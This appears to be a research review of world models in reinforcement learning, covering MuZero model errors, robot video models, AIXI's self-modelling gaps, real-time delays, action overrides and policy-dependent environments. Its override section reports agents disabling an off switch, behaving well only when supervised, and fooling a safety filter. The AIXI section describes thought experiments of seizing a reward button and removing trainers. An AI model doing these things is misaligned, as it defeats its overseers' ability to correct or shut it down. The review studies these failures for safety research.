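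The researchers fed a sequence of actions into the model and added up the predicted rewards, discounting later ones. They compared the total with what the same actions earned in the real environment. When the actions came from MuZero's own behaviour policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest ones they tested. Those were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, the same lengths over which MuZero had trained its model.

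He and colleagues tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. In each state, they ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. Less likely sequences tended to have larger errors in all three environments and throughout training. The pattern seemed to become clearer as training continued, possibly because the agents became more predictable and so collected less varied data.

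Many of those sequences would be foolish, so the researchers also tested the models on policies worth considering. They saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate its policy from another. Models were most accurate when evaluating the policy from their own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. This limits planning, because an agent can't find a better policy by searching with a model that doesn't predict better results for it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for good and bad play to earn different rewards.

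In their last experiments, He and colleagues tested planning by comparing MuZero's usual search, in which the policy's probabilities (the policy prior) guide the choice of actions, with a "free search" that gives every action the same prior probability. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model, so that the results would depend on how well the model predicts. This is harsher on the model than ordinary MuZero search, because random rollouts contain many actions that are unlikely under the policy.

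Free search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat after some training, but much less well than with the real dynamics. With the policy prior and enough simulations, search in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander outperformed the policy alone, though the gain was small compared with what the real dynamics allowed. In Breakout, more simulations improved the search, but it never beat the policy alone.

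In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt the search more when it used the learned model than when it used the real dynamics, which suggests that model errors were part of the cause. The same was not true in Breakout, so the failure there may have had other causes. Hamrick et al. had blamed MuZero's value estimates for the collapse of a search that ignored the prior. He et al. removed those estimates from the search and still found a problem. The two explanations are compatible, since the value network and the dynamics function both learn from the agent's own play.

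The search rule shows how the prior protects the agent. At each state s, MuZero examines the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c π(a | s) √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q is the action's estimated value, π its prior probability, N(a) the number of times the search has tried it, N the total for all actions, and c a factor that changes slowly with N. Suppose a MuZero-style warehouse robot has a prior of 95 per cent for "left" and 5 per cent for "right", and that the two have equal estimated values. Out of 50 simulations, the search will try "right" about twice. With equal priors it would try "right" 25 times. If the same priors apply at the next junction, a search of this size won't examine two right turns in a row at all, so it can't be misled by what the model predicts for them.

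He and colleagues checked this explanation in Cart Pole, using agents early in training. The model made smaller errors on the sequences searched with the policy prior than on those searched without it. The planner therefore supplies knowledge about the agent that the dynamics function leaves out, because it uses a prediction of the agent's behaviour to choose which actions to feed in.

He and colleagues speculate that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a richer way to represent values and policies, rather than by finding better plans. They caution that models trained differently may behave differently. For example, a model that has to reconstruct images, as Dreamer's does, gets more information from each recorded step and might generalise better from little data.

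### Robot models trained on experts

Video models for robots often learn from demonstrations by experts, which contain few mistakes. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues present WorldEcho, a test of whether such models show what a commanded action would really do. It contains 1,750 sequences of actions across 50 tasks in the robot simulator RoboTwin, of five kinds:

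- expert actions, replayed from their original starting point
- expert actions transferred to a different starting point
- expert actions with small changes
- actions chosen by a learned policy
- actions drawn from the whole range that the robot can carry out.

For each sequence, the simulator shows what really happens, including failures. A separate network estimates the position and rotation of the robot's grippers in both the generated video and the simulator's, and WorldEcho measures the distance between the two paths. A generated video that is blurred, jerky or missing part of the robot receives a fixed penalty instead.

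Chen and colleagues tested six models trained only on expert demonstrations. Every model's error was higher on the other four kinds of action than on the expert's own, by 0.022 to 0.048 metres on WorldEcho's combined scale. Some videos were visibly degraded. Others looked plausible but showed the wrong movement, which is more dangerous because a viewer can't tell from the picture that anything is wrong.

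In one example, a policy's actions failed to pick up a cup in the simulator. Given the same actions, the world model generated a video of the robot lifting the cup and pouring out its contents. Chen and colleagues say this is consistent with a bias towards the successful behaviour in the demonstrations. Such errors can harm a policy that learns from the generated videos. When the researchers used a world model called CtrlWorld to reproduce an existing method for improving policies this way, the policy's success rate on one task fell from 59 per cent to 46 and then to 14 over two rounds of training.

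Their remedy, WorldSync, makes three changes to training. It adds simulated examples of all four kinds of non-expert action. It trains an auxiliary network to predict the robot's movement from the video model's internal features, which forces those features to contain the movement, and discards this network afterwards. Finally, it uses pairs of recordings that begin with the same scene and continue with different actions. If Δ* is the true difference between the two outcomes and Δ the difference that the model predicts, the extra loss is

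‖Δ − Δ*‖².

A model that ignores its action input predicts no difference and pays the full penalty.

On ten of the tasks, a basic model trained on expert data had an error of 0.0352. Wider data alone reduced this to 0.0264, and the two additional losses reduced it to 0.0193, so wider data accounted for a little over half of the improvement. Wider data also lowered the error of all six earlier models on the full test. The best of them, DreamDojo, went from 0.0313 to 0.0237, almost the same as WorldSync's 0.0234. But the added examples were of the same kinds as the test sequences, so these results don't show how the models would handle a kind of action missing from both.

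Chen and colleagues then used WorldSync and the expert-trained CtrlWorld to improve policies for real robots. They first added filters that discard generated videos with little progress or inconsistent movement. The table gives success rates in per cent, each from 25 trials. Cup stacking had two rounds of improvement, and the other tasks had one.

| Task | Initial policy | Improved with CtrlWorld | Improved with WorldSync |
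|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 48 | 56 | 68 |
| Packing a box | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Moving bread from a toaster | 76 | 84 | 96 |
| Collecting pens | 72 | 64 | 88 |

WorldSync did better than CtrlWorld on every task, although a gap of 12 percentage points is only three trials out of 25. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the wider data and how much from the new losses, because CtrlWorld had neither.

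### When rollouts predict real success

Other robot experiments had more favourable results. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy's score inside a world model predicts its score on a real robot. The correlation ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, placing a mug on a plate and sweeping up small pieces. The world model's scores were slightly too high in three of the four tasks.

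Several conditions helped. Each task had its own model, trained on about 600 recordings of "play", in which a person moves the robot around without always performing the task. Such recordings cover more kinds of action than expert demonstrations. The researchers also restricted some movements. In the block-pushing task, for example, the robot's grippers could move only in a plane. The 20 starting positions for each task came from the range in the training data.

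The policies had learned from real recordings, so they could not have learned to exploit the model's errors. The correlation might weaken if an engineer kept adjusting a policy to raise its score in the model. The correlation also concerns average scores, which can be accurate even when the model gets individual attempts wrong. WorldEcho checks each sequence of actions separately, which is a stricter test.

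The model was also useful for producing training data. People controlled the simulated robot to record 100 demonstrations per task, and Wang and colleagues trained policies on these or on the same number of real ones. One type of policy averaged 87.9 per cent with generated data and 90.3 with real data, and another averaged 76.2 and 73.6 respectively. A third did clearly better with real data, averaging 73.1 per cent with generated data and 88.8 with real data. Here too the actions came from people performing the task sensibly, so the model didn't have to predict the results of strange ones.

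### Avoiding the errors or correcting them

If an engineer wants to know what would happen after a right turn, the most direct way to improve the model's prediction is to collect more data on right turns. The other common remedies steer the planner away from unreliable predictions. This may be enough for an agent that only has to act well, but it leaves the model unreliable for some of the actions an engineer might ask about.

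MuZero's policy prior keeps imagined actions near known behaviour. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes a similar remedy for planners that use macro-actions, each of which stands for several smaller actions. The search exploited errors in the model's predictions for macro-actions, so the researchers kept it close to the data. However, an agent that stays close to past behaviour can hardly improve on it.

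Uncertainty penalties allow unfamiliar actions but lower their predicted reward. In the simplest version, the planner uses

r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u an estimate of the model's uncertainty and λ the weight given to caution. A common way to estimate u is to train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1.2 for "right" with an uncertainty of 0.8, and 1.0 for "left" with an uncertainty of 0.1. With λ = 1, the values become 0.4 and 0.9, so the robot goes left. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) lists several methods based on this principle, including MOPO, which penalises uncertainty in this way, and MOReL, which discourages the policy from entering uncertain regions. The penalty fails if all the networks make the same mistake and therefore agree. It can also keep the robot out of an aisle that really is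 better.

Short rollouts limit how much error can accumulate. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) starts k-step rollouts from recorded states and derives a bound on the error in expected return. Model error contributes to this bound in proportion to k. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) instead varies the length, continuing each rollout only while the model appears reliable. With either method, the model can still mispredict the result of an untried action on the first step.

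Some evidence suggests that short plans limit how much the agent exploits the model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports little difference between predicted and actual returns when the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and suggests that this is because the agent looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners and found that predicted returns were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. The planners differed little, although one that follows the model's gradients might be expected to exploit errors more than one that samples plans at random. Much of the excess probably came from a value estimate that was designed to be biased upward.

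Wider data can correct the predictions, but collecting it may mean letting the agent fail. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested rewarding the agent for reaching situations that their predictive model M predicts badly, which is reasonable in a video game but would mean causing accidents on a public road. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore stages the failures in a driving simulator. Partly trained driving policies and deliberate disturbances produce the mistakes, and an expert policy labels every situation with the action it would have taken and an estimate of future reward. A world model trained on these recordings learns what mistakes lead to. The planner then penalizes predicted collision risk, and the model continues to learn from the planner's driving.

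In the CARLA driving simulator, SAFER completed 95 per cent of each route on average, more than any other method in the comparison. These tests gave the planner an overhead view built from the simulator's own information, which a real car wouldn't have. Even the staged failures can't cover every manoeuvre, so Qu and colleagues also built in some knowledge of driving by training the part of the model that predicts collisions so that braking harder never raises the predicted risk.

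## Which facts about the agent itself does the model leave out?

A world model does include many facts about its agent. Suppose the warehouse robot has a single battery that powers both its motors and its on-board computer. The robot's arm appears in the camera image, so the model can learn how the arm moves after each command. If the observations include the battery gauge, the model can also learn that driving up a ramp uses more charge than driving along a level aisle. A model can also predict the end of an episode. Ha and Schmidhuber's model predicted the agent's death in the shooting game, and Dreamer predicts a flag that indicates whether the episode continues.

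A model of this kind may correctly predict that one more trip up the ramp will empty the battery, but it doesn't connect the battery with the robot's decisions. A program on the on-board computer makes those decisions and needs power and time to run, but p(o′ | h, a) has no term for that program.

### The computer can fail

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has this gap by definition. Demski and Garrabrant give the rule by which it chooses its action at step k:

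aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum covers every program q that turns the agent's actions into the observations and rewards in question. A program ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so simpler environments count for more. The other sums average over what AIXI might observe, and each max picks the best action for one step, from the present step k to the final step m.

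The later max operators assume that AIXI will still be choosing the best action at step m, whatever happens before then. No environment program can represent a failure of this assumption, because a program only turns actions into observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, whose policy is "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment".

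Suppose AIXI controlled the robot, which can reach a junction by a ramp or by a level aisle. One turn at the junction earns 10 points and the other earns nothing. The ramp saves time, which is worth 2 points, but it drains the battery so much that the computer malfunctions and the robot turns at random. AIXI's rule assumes the correct turn on both routes, so it values the ramp at 2 + 10 = 12 points and the aisle at 10. A random turn earns 5 points on average, so the ramp is really worth 2 + 5 = 7. Repeated trips may not correct the mistake, because if AIXI's history records the random turns as its own actions, it shows wrong turns earning nothing, which AIXI already expected.

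In the extreme case, known as the anvil problem, a robot running an approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens, because it has no hypothesis in which its choices depend on that computer. AIXI considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so none of them can contain it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that, for the same reason, none can contain a second AIXI agent.

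Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that AIXI can nonetheless represent one part of dying. Some environment programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts (an observation with its reward) can add up to less than one. The shortfall after history h and action a is

L = 1 − Σₑ P(e | h, a),

where e is the next percept. Martin and colleagues interpret L as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that AIXI values this exactly as it would value a permanent state with a reward of zero.

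Because everything after death counts as zero, an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards are positive, but will seek death if they are all negative. The same can happen with Dreamer's continuation flag, which also counts everything after the end as zero. Suppose the robot loses a point at every step until it delivers its parcel. If delivery takes 40 steps and the battery would run flat after 5 steps on the ramp, the robot loses 5 points by running the battery flat and 40 by delivering the parcel. The designer can prevent this by giving a flat battery a large explicit penalty.

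AIXI also has trouble learning how likely death is. Suppose it starts with two equally credible hypotheses: either each trip up the ramp has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the computer, or the ramp is safe. After the computer survives 100 trips, the probability of the first hypothesis has fallen to 0.6 per cent. Only the computer's destruction would be evidence for that hypothesis, and AIXI wouldn't be there to learn from it. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk tends to zero along the course of action it follows, even if the real risk stays the same. AIXI can still believe in dangers it has always avoided, such as a cliff it has never stepped off.

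Robot logs can have a similar bias. If the on-board computer writes the log, logging stops when the battery runs out, so the failure never appears in the log unless an outside system adds it.

A correct self-model wouldn't make exploration safe. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies agents that explore enough to eventually become optimal in any computable environment. Such an agent has to try everything, including something that will destroy it if destruction remains possible. The anvil problem can lead to the same accident, because an agent like AIXI can't work out beforehand what the anvil would do to its later decisions.

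### The world moves while the agent thinks

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual formalism assumes that the environment doesn't change while the agent selects its action. This assumption holds for a chess position, but not for a robot near a moving forklift. Researchers often make it true by pausing the simulator.

In their alternative, the agent has exactly one time step to choose, and the environment continues to change during that step:

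P(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

While the robot carries out aₜ, its policy computes aₜ₊₁ from a state that will be out of date when that action begins. The state s is no longer enough to predict the future, which also depends on the pending action. Ramstedt and Pal therefore add the pending action to the state. They prove that an agent taking turns with this enlarged environment behaves exactly like one acting in the original environment in real time.

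Ramstedt and Pal also tested Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm that has no world model and was designed for turn-taking. It did worse in real-time versions of standard control tasks, where it had to learn from data that each action takes effect one step late. They built this fact into a new algorithm, which learned much faster in real time. On four of six tasks, the new algorithm even beat Soft Actor-Critic in environments that paused while it chose an action, though they think this came from using one network for both the policy and the value estimate.

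A world model with a memory has the earlier actions in its history, so it can learn a fixed delay. Longer delays cause losses that even a perfect prediction can't remove. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a simple default behaviour, such as standing still or repeating the last action, takes over while the agent is computing. It divides the reward the agent loses, compared with the best policy acting at every step, into losses from learning, inaction and delay.

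Suppose the warehouse changes every tenth of a second and the robot needs a full second to choose. If it makes one decision at a time, its policy controls one step in ten and the default behaviour controls the other nine. In the worst case, where the default is always a poor choice, this loss continues however long the robot trains. Ten copies of the policy with staggered starting times can supply an action at every step, which removes the loss from inaction. But each action still depends on an image that is a second old. In the worst case, the loss from delay grows at least in proportion to

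1 − pⁿ,

where n is the number of steps that pass during the computation and p is the probability of the likeliest next state in the least predictable situation. With n = 10, this is about 0.10 if p is 0.99 and about 0.65 if p is 0.9. In a deterministic environment it is zero.

Riemer and colleagues trained networks to play real-time versions of Game Boy games such as Tetris and Pokémon. Staggering let them use much larger networks than earlier methods could. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead proposes computing the layers of one network in parallel, so a network with N layers can output actions N times as often.

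If the robot's battery runs low and its processor slows down to save power, a decision that took one second now takes two, and n rises from 10 to 20. Planning also uses charge, so two trips with identical turns can leave different amounts in the battery if the planner ran 50 simulations per turn on one trip and 800 on the other. A model that receives only the turns can't distinguish these trips in advance, so it predicts an average over the amounts of planning in the logs. Riemer and colleagues don't cover policies whose computing time depends on the situation, which they leave to future work.

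### The executed action may not be the chosen one

When the battery falls below 10 per cent, a safety controller sometimes overrides the robot's planner and steers towards the charger. The log can then record the action that the planner chose, the action that the motors executed, or both. Write c for the chosen action and a for the executed one. A model trained on executed actions learns p(o′ | h, a), while a model trained on chosen actions learns

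p(o′ | h, c) = Σₐ P(a | h, c) p(o′ | h, a).

Suppose a right turn leads to a delivery 90 per cent of the time, steering to the charger never does, and the controller overrides 80 per cent of decisions to turn right by steering to the charger. The model trained on executed actions gives "right" a 90 per cent chance of a delivery, which is the effect of actually turning right. The model trained on chosen actions gives it 0.2 × 90 = 18 per cent, which is the effect of deciding to turn right. A planner that uses the first model will overrate "right" as long as the controller is active. The second model becomes wrong as soon as an engineer removes the controller or changes its settings, because its predictions include the controller's effects as well as the warehouse's.

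Keeping both actions avoids this. *Discovering Agents* (2022) represents the override as a separate chance variable between the agent's decision and the next state. The agent can't observe this variable when it decides.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives the general theory. It adds a rule P(a | π, s) to the usual formalism, which is the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent has policy π. This rule can depend on the whole policy, not only on the action the policy selects in s. It covers safety controllers, worn-out motors and damage to the agent itself.

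They compared four learning algorithms, none of which uses a world model:

- Q-learning values an action as if the agent could execute the best action at every later step.
- Virtual Sarsa values it as if the agent's own later choices would always go through.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the later actions that really get executed, but ignores any override of the present action.
- Evolution strategies compare only the total rewards that complete policies earn.

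In one test, set in a small grid, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In another, the agent can earn a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. None behaved well in both tests, because each algorithm either accounted for interference with its later actions or didn't. The whisky has the same effect as the ramp that makes the robot's computer malfunction. The whisky results are experimental evidence that a trained agent can damage its own ability to choose in return for a small reward.

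In a third test, the agent asks to perform a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the other. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, completing it earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, and the agent loses 3. The table shows the behaviour each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs, with the average reward that follows from these rules.

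| Algorithm | Asks for | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that asked for reality and always completed the task would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies beat this by behaving well in simulation, where the supervisor was checking, and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. They also mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

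Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the best policy for an environment without overrides, provided that every action is executed in every state again and again. A planner that searched perfectly through an accurate world model trained on executed actions would find the same policy, so it should ignore overrides too. Ignorance of the off switch can be useful, and Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers hide some facts from agents to make them easier to control.

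Designers can also choose what to record for each kind of interference. If the log contained the action a Q-learning agent chose after drinking the whisky, the agent would learn that whisky makes its choices unreliable, while the off-switch data could still contain executed actions. This works when the override depends only on the state and on what the policy does there, but not for the supervisor in the third test, who responds to what the policy would do in other states.

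### Today's action can change tomorrow's policy

Suppose engineers retrain the robot's policy every night on the day's recordings. A slow practice drive would use 5 per cent of the battery, but the recording would teach the policy to brake more efficiently and save 1 per cent on each of the next 20 trips, so the drive is worth taking. In a Dreamer-style rollout, however, every later action comes from the current policy, so the rollout includes the battery used on the drive but none of the savings. If the model already predicts the effects of better braking, the policy could learn it from rollouts and wouldn't need the drive.

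A model with a free action input can represent some kinds of learning. AIXI will give up immediate reward for information that helps it rule out environment programs, because this affects which actions look best later. Dreamer's memory can carry a discovery from one step of a rollout to the next. Both leave out changes to the procedure that turns information into actions. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this distinction with Alexei, the video-game player, and Emmy, who lives inside her environment. Alexei may gather information to find out which game he is playing, but never to change how he thinks, and he can treat himself as "an unchanging indivisible atom". Emmy can improve herself, and she has to make sure that the improvements don't alter her goals in ways she would object to.

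Rewarding an agent for improving itself wouldn't make its model represent how the improvement affects its later choices. In Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, one speaker proposes rewarding AIXI whenever it seems about to upgrade its hardware. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn which movements earn the reward, but wouldn't represent that an upgrade would improve its later choices. This argument is about an ideal agent, and the claim that trained world models leave out the agent's learning also rests on reasoning about their design.

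### The reward comes from a machine

Most world models predict the reward as well as the next observation, and they learn to predict the reward from recorded numbers that a device or program produced. On the robot, a program might award a point for every minute the battery gauge reads above 20 per cent. The designer wants a charged battery, but the model learns to predict the program's output. Reward tampering means gaining reward by changing the machinery that produces it, for example by jamming the gauge at 100 per cent.

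If the recordings contain no tampering, the model has to extrapolate the effect of tampering from other situations. If the robot once bumps the gauge and receives points while the battery is nearly empty, the model can learn that bumping the gauge leads to points. A planner will then treat points from a jammed gauge as equal to points from a charged battery.

AIXI receives its reward from outside, as part of each percept, so it can represent some kinds of tampering well. *The Problem with AIXI* describes a case in which people press a button to reward AIXI. From the pattern of rewards, AIXI would learn about the button and the people, and conclude that the best policy is to seize the button and stop anyone who might interfere. The button is in the environment, so an environment program can describe what happens when AIXI presses it. Such a program can't describe a fault in the part of AIXI's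 computer that adds up the rewards, because that part belongs to the deciding process.

Punishing the agent for dangerous behaviour has a related weakness. In the dialogue, trainers punish AIXI whenever it approaches a cliff. AIXI sees their hands move towards the punishment button, infers that the punishments would stop if the hands were gone, and tests this when it can. A reader suggests defining the agent's goal over the state of the world instead of a reward signal, so that the robot's goal would be a charged battery rather than a high reading. The designer would still have to specify what counts as a charged battery within the model.

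Like the anvil problem, these are thought experiments about an agent that nobody can build. The agents in Langlois and Everitt's third test exploited a flaw in their reward, but they could not alter the program that computed it.

### Can engineers add the missing facts?

An engineer might reply that the observations can include each of these facts. The robot could report its processor's voltage and speed, the pending action and its policy's version number. Alternatively, the engineer could move the agent-environment boundary so that parts of the robot's computer count as environment.

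*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers an Atari agent that shrinks each screen image before using it. The shrinking can count as part of the agent or part of the environment. The choice changes the definition of the best possible value function, but many algorithms perform the same calculations either way.

Jiang illustrates this with two equally likely situations that a learner can't tell apart. The only action earns 1 in one situation and 0 in the other, and the learner estimates 0.5 for both. If the environment causes the confusion, there is only one situation with a random reward, so the estimate is right and a standard theorem guarantees an average of 0.5. If the agent causes it, the estimate is wrong in both situations, and the same theorem guarantees only −0.5. The learner earns an average of 0.5 in both cases.

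Moving the boundary between agent and environment matters when it changes what the agent or model receives. Recording the chosen action instead of the executed one changes the training data, as does adding the processor's speed to the record. Jiang gives the example of a planner that saves a copy of a simulator's entire memory and restores it to return to an earlier state. The copy includes the state of the random-number generator, so a game that looks random to a player is completely predictable to the planner. Demonstrations from such a planner can be useless to a learner who sees only the screen.

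Extra observations can therefore solve much of the robot's problem. A model that receives the voltage can predict that the processor will slow down, and a planner can avoid the ramp if low voltage has led to poor results before. Another reader of Bensinger's dialogue says that Hutter similarly expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice, because an agent with a camera sees its own hand writing and can build up a model of its hardware. The reader makes an exception for the part that produces and stores the actions.

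Bensinger also considers sensors for that part. A scanner could report the state of every transistor in AIXI's computer. AIXI could then predict what the scanner would report after an accident, but it would still choose actions on the assumption that it will take the best action at every later step.

Detailed readings of the computer also create a difficulty for a learned model, because the more completely they describe how the computer decides, the less the model can learn from the data about any other decision. Suppose the readings predict the robot's next turn correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. In 10,000 recorded visits to junctions, only about ten then contain a turn that the readings didn't predict. If the policy is deterministic and the readings reveal everything it uses, there are none. If the engineer then asks what happens after "right" given a history which shows that the computer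 has settled on "left", the data contain no examples of that case.

Random exploration restores the data's coverage of the actions possible in each situation. If a random-number generator replaces one turn in ten after the scanner has taken its readings, the data will include turns that the readings didn't predict. But the generator then determines those turns, and the model doesn't represent how.

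Moving the policy into the environment has a similar result. The free input might then be an instruction, such as "fetch parcel 12", and the model would predict the robot's turns together with its camera images. It could learn that the policy makes more mistakes at low voltage. But something still has to choose the instruction, and the model now treats that choice as a free input, as it previously treated the turns. If the engineer moves this process into the model too, another may take its place. Whatever supplies a free action input is outside the model by definition, until no free input remains and the model becomes a joint model. This also applies to MuZero, which predicts its own choices but doesn't use those predictions in its dynamics function.

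| Missing fact | What an engineer can add | What the model still lacks | Evidence that the omission matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer can fail | Voltage, temperature, an end-of-episode label | The dependence of later free actions on the computer | Theory for AIXI; whisky test with small trained agents |
| Thinking takes time | The pending action, the processor's speed | The length of a search that hasn't happened yet | Trained agents in simulated control tasks and games |
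| Something can override the action | Both the chosen and the executed action | Overrides that depend on the whole policy | Small trained agents |
| Learning changes the policy | The policy's version number | The effect of today's recordings on later versions | Argument only |
| A machine computes the reward | The state of the gauge and its program | Whether a high reward reflects what the designer wanted | Argument about AIXI |

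Researchers have also tried to rebuild AIXI without the boundary. Wyeth and Hutter propose a version that predicts its own actions and observations together, and they review several other attempts. The most radical of these, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, makes the agent a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Anything in that universe can then alter the agent. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

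Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle to put the agent and its possible environments on the same level of computability, so an environment can contain the agent's own calculation. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, which they call a serious limitation, so the theory doesn't yet describe a robot whose decisions take time and drain its battery.

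## What if the environment responds to the policy and not only to the action?

Suppose the warehouse robot always stops when it and a forklift reach a junction at the same time. In the first week, the forklift drivers don't know this and slow down too, so the log shows that stopping delays the robot by about two seconds. By the third month, the drivers have learned that the robot's policy is to stop, and they no longer leave it a gap. Stopping now delays the robot much longer, although the camera shows the same scene and the robot takes the same action.

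A world model with a free action input assumes that, given the history and the action, the policy makes no further difference to what happens:

P(o′ | h, a, π) = p(o′ | h, a) for every policy π.

The standard definition of a world model, as in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), takes the history and the action as inputs but not the policy. It assumes that the agent affects the environment only through its actions, which is part of the Cartesian boundary between the two. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider this assumption accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or video games. It fails when someone predicts the agent or adapts to its habits.

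### Drivers, viewers and opponents

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driverless car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way every day. Suppose the careful days have so few accidents that the longer trips are worth it, and the company then sells many cars that always drive carefully. Drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut them off, so trips take much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The paper cites real reports of people bullying cautious driverless cars.

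Choosing the style at random rules out confounding, but the experiment still gives the wrong answer about the cars on sale because it varied the car's action while other drivers' expectations stayed the same.

Users of a recommendation system adapt too. Someone may want to watch a cat video but skip it to avoid getting cat video recommendations for weeks, so whether a recommendation succeeds depends partly on how the system usually responds to clicks. A policy for routing traffic changes where congestion forms. In chess, an opponent who has studied a program's games can prepare for the opening it plays most often, so the replies to its moves change even though the rules stay the same.

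Bell and colleagues think that in most real situations, only part of the environment responds to the policy. Most of a car's surroundings, for example, respond only to what the car does.

### A predictor who knows the policy

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, isolates the environment's dependence on the policy. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the million in the opaque box if he expects the agent to take only that box. Demski and Garrabrant list environments that contain trustworthy predictions of the agent as an open problem in decision theory.

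Suppose a program plays this game thousands of times and takes one box with probability q. The predictor knows q, but can't foresee the random draw that decides each round, so he fills the opaque box with probability q. In a log of these rounds, the box is full equally often whichever action the program takes. A world model trained on the log therefore predicts average winnings of

1,000,000 q for one box, and

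1,000,000 q + 1,000 for both.

At q = 0.9, these are $900,000 and $901,000. Both figures are correct for a program that goes on taking one box nine times in ten. But a planner that uses them will choose both boxes, and training will push q down. The policy's actual average is

V(q) = 1,000,000 q + 1,000 (1 − q),

so each percentage point off q costs $9,990. Once q reaches zero, the opaque box is always empty and the program earns $1,000 a round. Retraining on these rounds doesn't help, because two boxes now pay $1,000 and one box would pay nothing. A program that always took one box would earn $1,000,000.

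At every stage, the model's predictions were accurate for the policy that produced its data. The error came from using those predictions to choose a different policy.

The outcome also depends on which rounds are in the log. Suppose the log contains equal numbers of rounds from an old policy with q = 0.9 and a newer one with q = 0.1, as an agent's store of past experience might. One-boxing is a sign that the old policy was playing, and the box was usually full under that policy. The box is full in 82 per cent of the one-box rounds and 18 per cent of the two-box rounds, so the model predicts $820,000 for one box and $181,000 for both. The policy version is a confounder, but here it leads the planner to the better choice. If the model's history identifies which policy is playing, the correlation between the action and the box's contents disappears, and the planner goes back to taking both boxes.

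### A predictor who foresees the action

Now suppose the predictor foresees the action itself, including the result of any random draw, and is right 99 per cent of the time. In the log, the opaque box is full in 99 per cent of one-boxing rounds and 1 per cent of two-boxing rounds. A model fitted to this log predicts $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so the planner takes one box. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent this version. They study the version where the predictor knows only the policy. They consider it more realistic for AI because someone with a program's source code can know the probability of each action without foreseeing each draw.

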